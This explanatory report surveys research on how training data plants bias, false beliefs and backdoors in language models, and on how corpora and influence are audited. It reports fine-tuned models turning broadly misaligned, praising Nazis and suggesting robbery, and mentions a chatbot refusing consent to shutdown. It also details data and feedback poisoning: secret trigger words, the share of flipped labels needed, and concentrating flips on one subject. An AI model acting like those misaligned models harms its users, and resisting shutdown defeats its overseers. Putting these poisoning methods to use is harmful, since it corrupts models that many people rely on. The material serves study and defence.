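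### The effect of partisan text

Political leanings can enter a model through respectable writing too. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. They first used a classifier to remove hateful posts so that they could study the effect of merely partisan text.

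The political compass test uses 62 statements to score social and economic leanings from −10 to 10. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score on this test from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most other shifts were small, and training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the models to the extremes. Critics object to the test's vague statements and unclear scoring, which make it a weak measure.

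In the next stage of the experiment, which did not depend on the questionnaire, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned four of the partisan versions of RoBERTa on the same examples of hate speech and misinformation. They then tested how well each version detected both. The table shows each version's scores, in per cent, for hate speech against different groups.

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
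|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

The models trained on left-leaning text were also better at catching misinformation from right-leaning outlets, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at catching it from left-leaning outlets. The differences were only a point or two for most groups, but they could affect many posts on a large platform. A developer could easily miss them, because the four models' overall scores on one of the two hate-speech datasets were within half a point.

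### Dialect prejudice beneath polite answers

Models can describe a group favourably when asked about it and still treat its members badly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, showed this without mentioning race. They gave models tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and in standardised American English. In one part of the experiment, the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy" and another beginning "I am so happy". The researchers asked the models what a person who says this tends to be like and compared the probabilities the models assigned to various adjectives.

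In a preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, when the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain these associations.

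The prejudice also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standardised English. For defendants who had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standardised English. No court decides cases this way, but employers do use software to screen job applicants and sometimes their social media posts.

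Training on human feedback made models' associations with African Americans more favourable when the prompt named the group, but had little effect when the prompt only used African American English. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did, and scored their associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The score rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named African Americans. When it used only the dialect, the score went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. Larger models showed less prejudice than smaller ones when the prompt mentioned race, but more when it used only the dialect.

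According to the researchers, this happens because developers know about open racism and remove it through filtering and preference training, but do nothing comparable about prejudice against dialects. The people who rate answers may also be prejudiced. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models, the programs that score answers during preference training, were on average 4% less accurate on text resembling African American English.

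Later models have the same problem. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found it in both downloadable and commercial models, and the bias was stronger when a model compared texts in the two dialects directly. A hiring program that ranks applicants against each other could therefore be more biased than one that assesses them separately.

### Whose words are in the corpus?

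Part of the bias comes from who gets written about. According to research cited by Thaler and colleagues, fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are of women, and many developers give Wikipedia extra weight in training.

When a group's own writing is scarce, other people's mockery of the group makes up a larger share of what a model learns about it. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that African American English accounts for between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, partly because filters remove it. Training data also contains parodies of the dialect by outsiders, which Hofmann and colleagues cite as a drastic example of the stereotypes that models learn from.

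People also tend to write more kindly about their own group than about others. For *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured the speaker's group and disparaged outsiders. A model would therefore probably learn a harsher picture of a group that appears in its corpus mainly as "they".

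Prejudice is also hard to measure in languages with little text online. Less than 2% of Dolma is in languages other than English. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that bias scores were slightly lower in languages with less text, by 0.017 for those with the least, but argues that this does not mean the models are fairer. A model that barely understands a sentence may have no preference between a stereotype and its opposite. The scores also respond weakly to obvious prejudice. The average rose by only 0.013 when the researchers began each English test with a statement that common stereotypes are true.

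### What if the association is accurate?

Some associations match real statistics. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly their embedding associated 50 occupations with women and the share of women in those jobs in the United States. A model that hadn't learned such patterns would be worse at predicting text, and removing every uneven association from a model would remove much of what it has learned.

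But text often distorts the statistics. Thaler and colleagues found that most occupations had a lower share of women in Dolma than in the American workforce. Some stereotypes have no statistical basis. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that nearly 1.4 million online images and videos showed women as younger than men across occupations and social roles, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. Nine language models had learned the same association. According to Nature Asia, ChatGPT made women 1.6 years younger than men on average when it wrote roughly 40,000 résumés, and it rated older male applicants more highly.

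A model can do harm by applying even an accurate figure to an individual. Suppose 80% of a country's engineers are men. If a model writes stories in which four out of five engineers are men, its stories match the workforce. But if it always writes "he" when translating sentences about engineers from a language without gendered pronouns, it will be wrong about every woman. If a hiring program gives a woman a lower score because few engineers are women, it is wrongly treating the share of women in the job as evidence of her ability.

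It is also unclear which statistics a model should match. American employment figures may be wrong for a user in another country, and they reflect the effects of past discrimination. Gadhia and colleagues used them as a reference point but said that models need not match them.

### Why this kind of bias goes unnoticed

A model can pick up prejudice from the number of stories about male engineers in its training data. A fact-checker can find and correct a false claim about a vaccine, but none of these stories contains anything to correct.

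Developers can also miss prejudice in the finished model, because many standard tests ask about it openly. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 showed no bias on three leading benchmarks but showed bias on tests modelled on the Implicit Association Test. A developer who relies on the benchmarks could conclude that preference training removed a prejudice when it only taught the model to answer direct questions politely.

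## How can fine-tuning data and annotators' ratings bring in falsehood or bias?

Developers use far less text in fine-tuning and preference training than in pretraining, so each example has more influence on the model. Suppose 500 example answers contain bad advice and average 300 tokens each, or 150,000 tokens in all. They would make up 0.0000025% of a corpus the size of Dolma 3, but about 8% of a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples. Fine-tuning also comes near the end of training, which helps explain why Souly and colleagues needed only a few dozen examples to plant a backdoor at this stage.

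Fine-tuning examples also resemble the conversations people will have with the model, which seems to matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a search through a million web documents for text linked to bad behaviour in models. The search found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these stories did not reliably make models behave badly, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same material did. It is unclear whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written wording caused the difference.

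### Bad answers that affect other subjects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training on one narrow kind of bad answer can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. The training data was 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After this fine-tuning, GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the examples. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They did not find it when the training code was secure, or when the user wanted insecure code for teaching (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

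Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether ordinary bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked the copies 44 questions likely to bring out bad behaviour. Wrong advice on any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, but correct advice did not. When the researchers asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

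The effect also appears in models other than GPT-4o. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that training on bad medical, financial or sports advice led to misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts on other subjects. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that models from four families, including Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights, became less aligned after training on insecure code.

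This probably happens because pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including villains and people who give terrible advice as a joke. If the fine-tuning examples are all wrong, the model can predict them more easily by imitating such a character, and it then adopts the rest of the character's behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that grew stronger after training on wrong answers. The most influential pattern was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

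A reviewer who reads the data could catch many of these examples, but might misjudge the risk by assuming, for instance, that bad car advice would harm only drivers and not someone who asks about money. Subtly wrong answers are harder to spot than obviously wrong ones, and they also caused slightly more misalignment.

It is less clear that honest mistakes would have this effect. In most of these experiments, a model had written all the answers to be wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. Fine-tuning on text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent.

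### Does good data undo the damage?

Wang and colleagues found the misalignment easy to reverse. They took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on the same amount of correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that such a repair may only hide the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

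They found the same with insecure code diluted by ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. With an instruction to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. Some misalignment remained when only 5% were. Training on 10,000 good conversations afterwards did not fully remove the behaviour.

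The two teams' results may not conflict. Wang and colleagues' test questions had nothing to do with code, so they could not show whether the behaviour would return when a prompt involved code. Their secure code may also have been a better remedy than general conversation, because it gave the model good examples in the setting where it had learned the bad behaviour. A developer who finds a bad batch of examples should therefore test the model on prompts that resemble the batch, as well as on standard questions.

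Dubiński and colleagues re-examined insecure code written for teaching, which had seemed harmless as training data. They found that GPT-4.1 trained on it was significantly misaligned when the test prompts also mentioned an educational purpose.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

Fine-tuning data can introduce problems that aren't visible in any of the examples, so reading the data may not reveal them. Developers often train one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up its teacher's preferences from text unrelated to those preferences, an effect they called subliminal learning.

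In the main experiment of *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed the 23% to 38% of sequences that broke the format rules and fine-tuned each student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student then named the teacher's favourite animal more often, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. Code, written reasoning and a misaligned teacher's numbers could also pass on traits.

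The trait seems to lie partly in how often the teacher uses each number. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only the frequencies of the first number in its answers. In small models, this preserved 40% to 92% of the effect, though a reviewer could read the whole dataset and find nothing wrong.

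Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how a teacher model can pass a preference to a student model trained on numbers the teacher generates. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student that starts as a copy of the same model can predict those numbers better if its own activity shifts in the same direction, which also makes it favour cats. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher as it generated the numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared. Different models represent cats in different ways, so the numbers rarely pass the preference to an unrelated model.

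The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In one set-up, LoRA fine-tuning raised the share of a model's answers that named wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. With a different instruction at the start of the conversation, or none, the share was under 20%. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning method.

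A trait can nevertheless survive a long chain of models. Vo and colleagues trained a model to favor owls, trained a fresh copy of the original on numbers the model generated, and repeated the process ten times. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% to 55.6% in the first copy and 21.1% in the tenth. Without its standard instructions, the tenth copy never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still showed the trait, so a test of its answers would have missed it. A test can also miss a trait that has changed along the way. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model may pick up a related preference instead of its teacher's.

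Merely choosing which examples to include can have a similar effect. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) took a published collection of preference data and kept the pairs of answers that best agreed with an instruction to be misaligned or to flatter the user. Training on these pairs produced those traits, even in models other than the one used to select them. Every pair was real, so checking them one by one would not reveal the problem.

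Hu and colleagues also developed a program to find such traits. It searches for the instruction that would make the dataset easiest for the model to predict. When they tried it on numbers from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Other programs can look for warning signs in the model. The pattern that Wang and colleagues linked to misalignment grew stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before their test questions showed any problem. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier research that proposed using similar patterns to flag suspicious datasets before training on them.

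### How ratings become a reward

Developers often use the comparisons from preference training to train a reward model, then train the chatbot to produce answers to which it gives a high score, or reward. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Waight and colleagues used to rank chatbots. In terms of rewards, the formula is:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for the two answers. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If a share p of raters prefers A, the gap between the rewards that fits their choices best is:

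r(A) − r(B) = ln [p / (1 − p)]

Suppose 80% of raters prefer an accurate answer to a false one. The gap between the two answers' rewards is ln (0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. If careless raters flip 10% of the labels at random, the share preferring the accurate answer falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, and the gap falls to 1.05. The accurate answer still gets the higher reward. The rewards would be equal only if raters flipped half of the labels at random.

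Flipped labels do much more damage when they are all on a single subject than when the same number are spread across many. For example, if a tenth of all comparisons are about vaccines, someone who flips a tenth of all labels could reverse every label on that subject.

| Labels flipped | Prefer the accurate answer on vaccines | Gap on vaccines | Prefer the accurate answer on other subjects | Gap on other subjects |
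|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10%, at random | 74% | 1.05 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10%, all on vaccines | 20% | −1.39 | 80% | 1.39 |

The chatbot would now receive a higher reward for false answers about vaccines. But 74% of all labels favour the accurate answer in both cases, so a developer who checked only that figure could not tell the two cases apart. If vaccines made up 1% of the comparisons, the overall figure would fall only from 80% to 79.4%. A real reward model also applies what it learns from one subject to others, which could weaken the false preference or spread it to other subjects.

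If most raters believe the same myth about vaccines, their honest ratings will train the model towards it, just as deliberately flipped labels would.

### Honest raters with different beliefs

Raters also disagree about matters of judgement, such as whether a post is offensive. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 social media posts and answer questions about their beliefs. People who endorsed racist beliefs more strongly tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). These people, and conservatives in general, were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, again linked racist beliefs to milder ratings of anti-Black posts.

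Perspective API, a popular program for detecting toxic text, gave anti-Black posts scores that were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs. The study was about labels for toxic language, not comparisons of chatbot answers, but developers also ask raters to judge which answer is less harmful. Developers who do not know who the raters are cannot tell whose idea of harm the model is learning.

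Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared the opinions of models and people directly. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls, and compared the results with the answers of 60 groups, such as Democrats and people over 65. Their measure was:

similarity = average over all questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

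N is the number of options on a question's scale, and W is the average distance the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" and the model always chooses the next option on a four-option scale, W is 1 and the similarity is 0.67.

The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model with no later training, and text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained on human feedback.

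| Political group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The model trained on feedback was less like every group, with the smallest difference for liberals and the largest for the very conservative. It tended to give one group's most common answer almost every time. For example, it gave the answer approving of President Biden with a probability above 99%. No real group is so uniform, so its scores fell for every group. Across the models, training on feedback shifted answers towards the opinions of educated and wealthy people.

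In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, Santurkar gives hired annotators' ratings as one explanation for some models' liberal opinions. Comparing the models cannot confirm this, because they differed in other ways, and example answers and company rules could also have shifted their opinions. These models are now old. Santurkar and colleagues also found that two of the generally liberal ones expressed conservative views on religion.

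Rating only for accuracy does not necessarily prevent political bias. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, such as scientific facts, after removing the few that were about politics. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the left-leaning statements earned higher rewards on average. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also favored the left-leaning statements.

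The leftward lean was strongest on subjects such as energy and labour unions, but on taxes both groups of reward models favoured right-leaning statements. The researchers suspected that true statements might share some feature of style with left-leaning ones, but a simple test supported this for only one of the four collections. They could not find the cause of the lean. The models may already have learned in pretraining which political camp tends to cite which facts. Another language model wrote the political statements, which may also have affected the result.

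Removing political content from a dataset evidently does not guarantee a politically neutral model. But it does not follow that left-leaning opinions are truer, or that the people who compiled the facts were biased.

### Raters who act in bad faith

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who wants the model to give harmful answers whenever a secret word appears. They found it easy to corrupt the reward model. With no bad labels, it gave the safer answer a higher reward about 75% of the time. With 0.5% bad labels, this fell to 44% when the secret word was present. On ordinary prompts, its accuracy hardly changed even with 10% bad labels, so routine tests would not have revealed the problem.

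Getting the behaviour into the finished chatbot was harder and required about 5% of the labels to be bad in models with up to 13 billion weights. Raters can influence which answers earn a high reward, but they don't write the chatbot's answers in the final stage of training. Few outsiders could supply 5% of the labels, though a large contractor might.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models with altered preference data in *PoisonBench*. They changed 3% of the preference pairs to make the models mention a company, a politician or a political topic after a trigger. The average increase in mentions ranged from less than one percentage point in one model to 82 points in another. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others.

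They also tried to make the models worse in particular ways by altering 5% of the pairs. On their scale, the trigger lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points and truthfulness by only 2 to 20. In another test, the triggers were the years 2024 and 2025, and the models also became less helpful when the prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027. A developer who removed the known triggers could therefore miss others that work.

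Fu and colleagues also tested a training method designed to tolerate wrong labels, but it reduced the average damage only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. Such methods rely on mistakes being random, whereas these changes all pushed the model in the same direction.

### False claims and the thumbs-up button

Some companies also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ordinary users give to a chatbot's answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who gets the chatbot to produce a false claim some of the time and gives it a thumbs-up whenever it does. One claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" lives in the African jungle. This user supplied a tenth of the 2,000 ratings in the training data.

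On multiple-choice questions, the model's rate of choosing the false claim rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on how the user phrased the requests. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones, that rate was still 73%, so the number of bad ratings seemed to matter more than their share. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

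The attack was much weaker when the researchers asked open questions such as "What is a wag?" With up to 5,000 ratings, 40% of them malicious, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animals and the fake news. It took 5,000 malicious ratings in a set of 10,000 to produce false claims in 16% of answers. No company is likely to let one person supply half of its ratings. The experiments also used models with 7 billion weights, and the effect was much smaller with another common training method.

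Preference training can teach a model false facts as well as a tone of voice. When the researchers wrote the training answers, which an ordinary user could not do, the model repeated the false claims in 93% of its answers to open questions. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach than invented facts. After 200 malicious ratings, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions.

Honest users can also introduce errors through their ratings. Hillel and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that confirm what they already believe, training rewards the model for repeating their mistakes.

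### More raters, written rules and automated judges

Having several people rate the same pair reduces the effect of careless mistakes. If each of three raters independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases, and two honest raters can outvote a malicious one. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, a single person wrote each prompt and rated the answers. They suggest giving these jobs to different people, so that a rater could not choose which prompts get a bad label.

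A majority vote does not correct a belief that most raters share, and it can hide real disagreement. Sap and colleagues therefore recommend recording raters' backgrounds and attitudes and looking beyond a single combined label. A developer could then check whether one group of raters is determining what counts as offensive. However, such records contain sensitive information, and they do not settle whose judgement the model should follow. Santurkar and colleagues caution that exactly matching the opinions of the American public may not be desirable.

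Written principles, such as a rule that raters should prefer an accurate answer to a flattering one, can make ratings more consistent. If the company publishes the principles, outsiders can also criticise them. But the people who write the principles have more influence than any single rater, and raters still have to decide what is accurate.

Many developers now use a language model to do the rating, because it is cheap and applies the same standard to millions of answers. But it also repeats its mistakes. A model that has learned a false claim about vaccines may rate the false answer higher every time, which has the same effect as a person flipping every label on one subject. Having the same model rate each answer three times would not help much. Models also tend to favor text written by other models, and reward models are less accurate on text resembling African American English. Using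 models from several developers would reduce the errors specific to one model, but not those that all of them learned from the same web pages.

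## How can anyone tell what is in a corpus and what it did?

Anyone with a copy of a training corpus can search it for a phrase, a claim or a website. Researchers who have only the finished model can test it for signs that it was trained on particular texts. Researchers need both the corpus and the model's weights to estimate which documents changed its answers, and the most accurate methods require too much computation to use on the largest models.

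### Counting and searching

Simple counts can reveal a lot about a corpus. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, an open corpus of 365 million English web pages from a single Common Crawl snapshot. Google's patent site supplied more text than any other site. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so much of their wording was probably machine-translated. In a sample of pages, just over half came from servers in the United States. Servers in India, which has tens of millions of English speakers, supplied only 3.4% as many pages as American servers did.

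Counting words can also reveal prejudice that no single page shows. The researchers collected the positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". Of these words, 73.2% were positive for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera. A question-answering model showed a similar bias when it had to guess, for example, whether a Jewish or an Arab woman was the bad driver. This similarity suggests that the corpus was a source of the model's bias but doesn't prove it.

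In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built general tools for examining text corpora and ran them on ten. Their program finds duplicates by hashing every document and looking for hashes that occur more than once. About half the documents in RedPajama, a corpus modelled on the training data of Meta's first Llama, were duplicates. The most frequent sequences of ten tokens were often junk, such as ten question marks in a row, which occurred 9 million times in C4.

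Their search tool uses an inverted index, which, like the index of a book, lists the documents that contain each word. A researcher can combine conditions, for example to find every document that mentions both a vaccine and infertility.

### How an index makes searches fast

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would be far too slow. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine that avoids this by sorting the corpus in advance. Its index is a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text, ordered by what comes next. For a corpus that consisted only of the words "the war ended and the war began", the list would be:

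| Starting position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 4 | and the war began |
| 7 | began |
| 3 | ended and the war began |
| 5 | the war began |
| 1 | the war ended and the war began |
| 6 | war began |
| 2 | war ended and the war began |

Both occurrences of "the war" are now next to each other. To find them, the program checks the middle entry of the list, works out which half the phrase must be in, and repeats this with that half. This takes about 40 steps for a list of a trillion positions. The program finds the first and last entries that begin with the phrase, and their places in the list give the number of occurrences.

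The real index stores only the tokens and the positions, which together take seven bytes per token. One machine took about two days to build an index for 1.4 trillion tokens. The program could then count the occurrences of a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

This kind of search requires an exact phrase, and an auditor may not know which phrases to look for. The auditor can instead start from a collection of known propaganda and look for pages that share sequences of words with it, as Waight and colleagues did when they compared Chinese web pages with scripted news. Two pages that share dozens of long sequences probably have a common source, while a short phrase such as "the president of the republic" appears on many pages. This method can find copies on any website, but only of material in the auditor's collection.

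### Tracing an answer back to the corpus

A search can also start from something a model wrote. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a program that does this for several of Ai2's models. It first finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. Many of these are everyday phrases, so it ranks them by how unlikely their words are:

P = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

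Here p(t₁) is the share of all training tokens that match the first token in the stretch, and the other terms are defined the same way. Long stretches and rare words both make P small. The program keeps the stretches with the lowest P, 23 of them for an answer of 458 tokens. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, then ranks all the fetched documents by how many distinctive words they share with the conversation.

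The search covers 3.2 billion documents and takes about 4.5 seconds. When a model said that Seattle's Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open pages with the same wording and usually see their web addresses. If the claim had been false, the user might have found out who published it.

The researchers warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer and is not evidence that the answer is true. A model can also reach a conclusion in its own words. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by one of Ai2's models and found little copying in any language. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its verdicts, though the verdicts were presumably much shorter.

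### Tests that need only the model

When a model completes a known text in a memorisation test, it may have learned the text or just guessed it. A model that had never seen the text but could guess each next token correctly half the time would get 20 in a row right about once in a million attempts, so an exact continuation would be strong evidence that the text, or a copy of it, was in the training data. But if the text was so formulaic that the model could guess each token 90% of the time, it would succeed in 12% of attempts, so Waight and colleagues checked how predictable the official phrases they used were.

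A model's failure to reproduce a text is much weaker evidence about its training data than success is. Suppose a model can recite 5% of the passages it trained on and 0.1% of other passages, and a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a passage was in the training data. The researcher should raise that estimate to 98% if the model recites the passage, but lower it only to 49% if it doesn't.

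A model may fail to recite a passage that it saw only a few times, and whether it recites a passage also depends on how the program picks each word. Liu, Min and colleagues found that text from Llama 2 shared longer sequences with an open corpus when the model always chose the most likely token than when it chose partly at random. A hundred failures would be stronger evidence than one that the model had not trained on the text, but only if the researcher knew how often the model recites similar text that it had definitely trained on.

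Comparing a model's answers across languages, as Waight and colleagues did, can detect the effect of millions of pages even if the model cannot recite any of them. But the comparison cannot identify the pages or rule out other causes, such as later training.

### Which documents changed the model?

The most direct way to measure a document's effect would be to train the model again without it. Data attribution methods try to predict the result without retraining. Many of them use influence functions, an idea from statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the influence of a document z as:

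influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The terms are:

- **θ:** the model's trained weights.
- **f:** whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as the log probability of a false answer.
- **∇f(θ):** the gradient of f, a list of how much f would change if each weight increased slightly. The small ᵀ lets the formula multiply this list by another and add up the results.
- **∇L(z, θ):** the gradient of the model's loss on the document. Training on the document pushes the weights in the opposite direction.
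- **H:** the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how sharply the average loss on the whole corpus curves as the weights change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose a model has one weight, ∇f is 3, H is 4 and ∇L is −2. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2), or 1.5. Adding a copy of the document to a corpus of N documents would raise f by about 1.5/N, and removing the document would lower f by the same amount. If H were 40, the influence would be only 0.15, because moving the weight would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus more steeply, so the document would shift the weight less.

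For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, which is rarely true of a language model.

Grosse and colleagues used an approximation on models with up to 52 billion weights, though they could search only part of the corpus. In one test, they looked for training text that had influenced a chatbot's answer refusing to consent to being shut down. The top results for a model with 810 million weights only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer, while the top result for the largest model was a story in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay.

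### TrackStar and MAGIC

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes TrackStar, a method that compares the gradients of a document and an answer. If the gradients are similar, training on the document pushes the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely. TrackStar divides each gradient entry by its typical size, so that a few volatile weights don't dominate, then uses random projection to compress the billions of entries to 65,536. A further correction, used in place of the Hessian, reduces the effect of patterns common to many documents or questions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two compressed gradients.

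The researchers ran TrackStar on all of C4 for a model with 8 billion weights. For 51.5% of the facts they tested, at least one of the ten highest-scoring passages stated the fact. For BM25, a standard search formula that matches words and doesn't use the model, the figure was 84.5%. But when they gave the model one extra training step on each passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, and BM25's by only 0.83. The passages that state a claim are therefore not always the ones that most increase a model's chance of repeating it. When the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California who was also called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name.

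Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate a document's effect through the whole training run instead of estimating it from the finished model. They give each document i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if it counts normally and 0 if it is absent. Their program works backwards through every training step and adds up how a small change in wᵢ would have affected the final result. For a set of documents S, the predicted effect of removing them is:

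change in f ≈ −Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the documents in S

To check the predictions, the researchers repeatedly removed a random 1% of a small model's fine-tuning examples and retrained it. The predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.97, while earlier methods' predictions were no better than guesses. The predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed more of the data.

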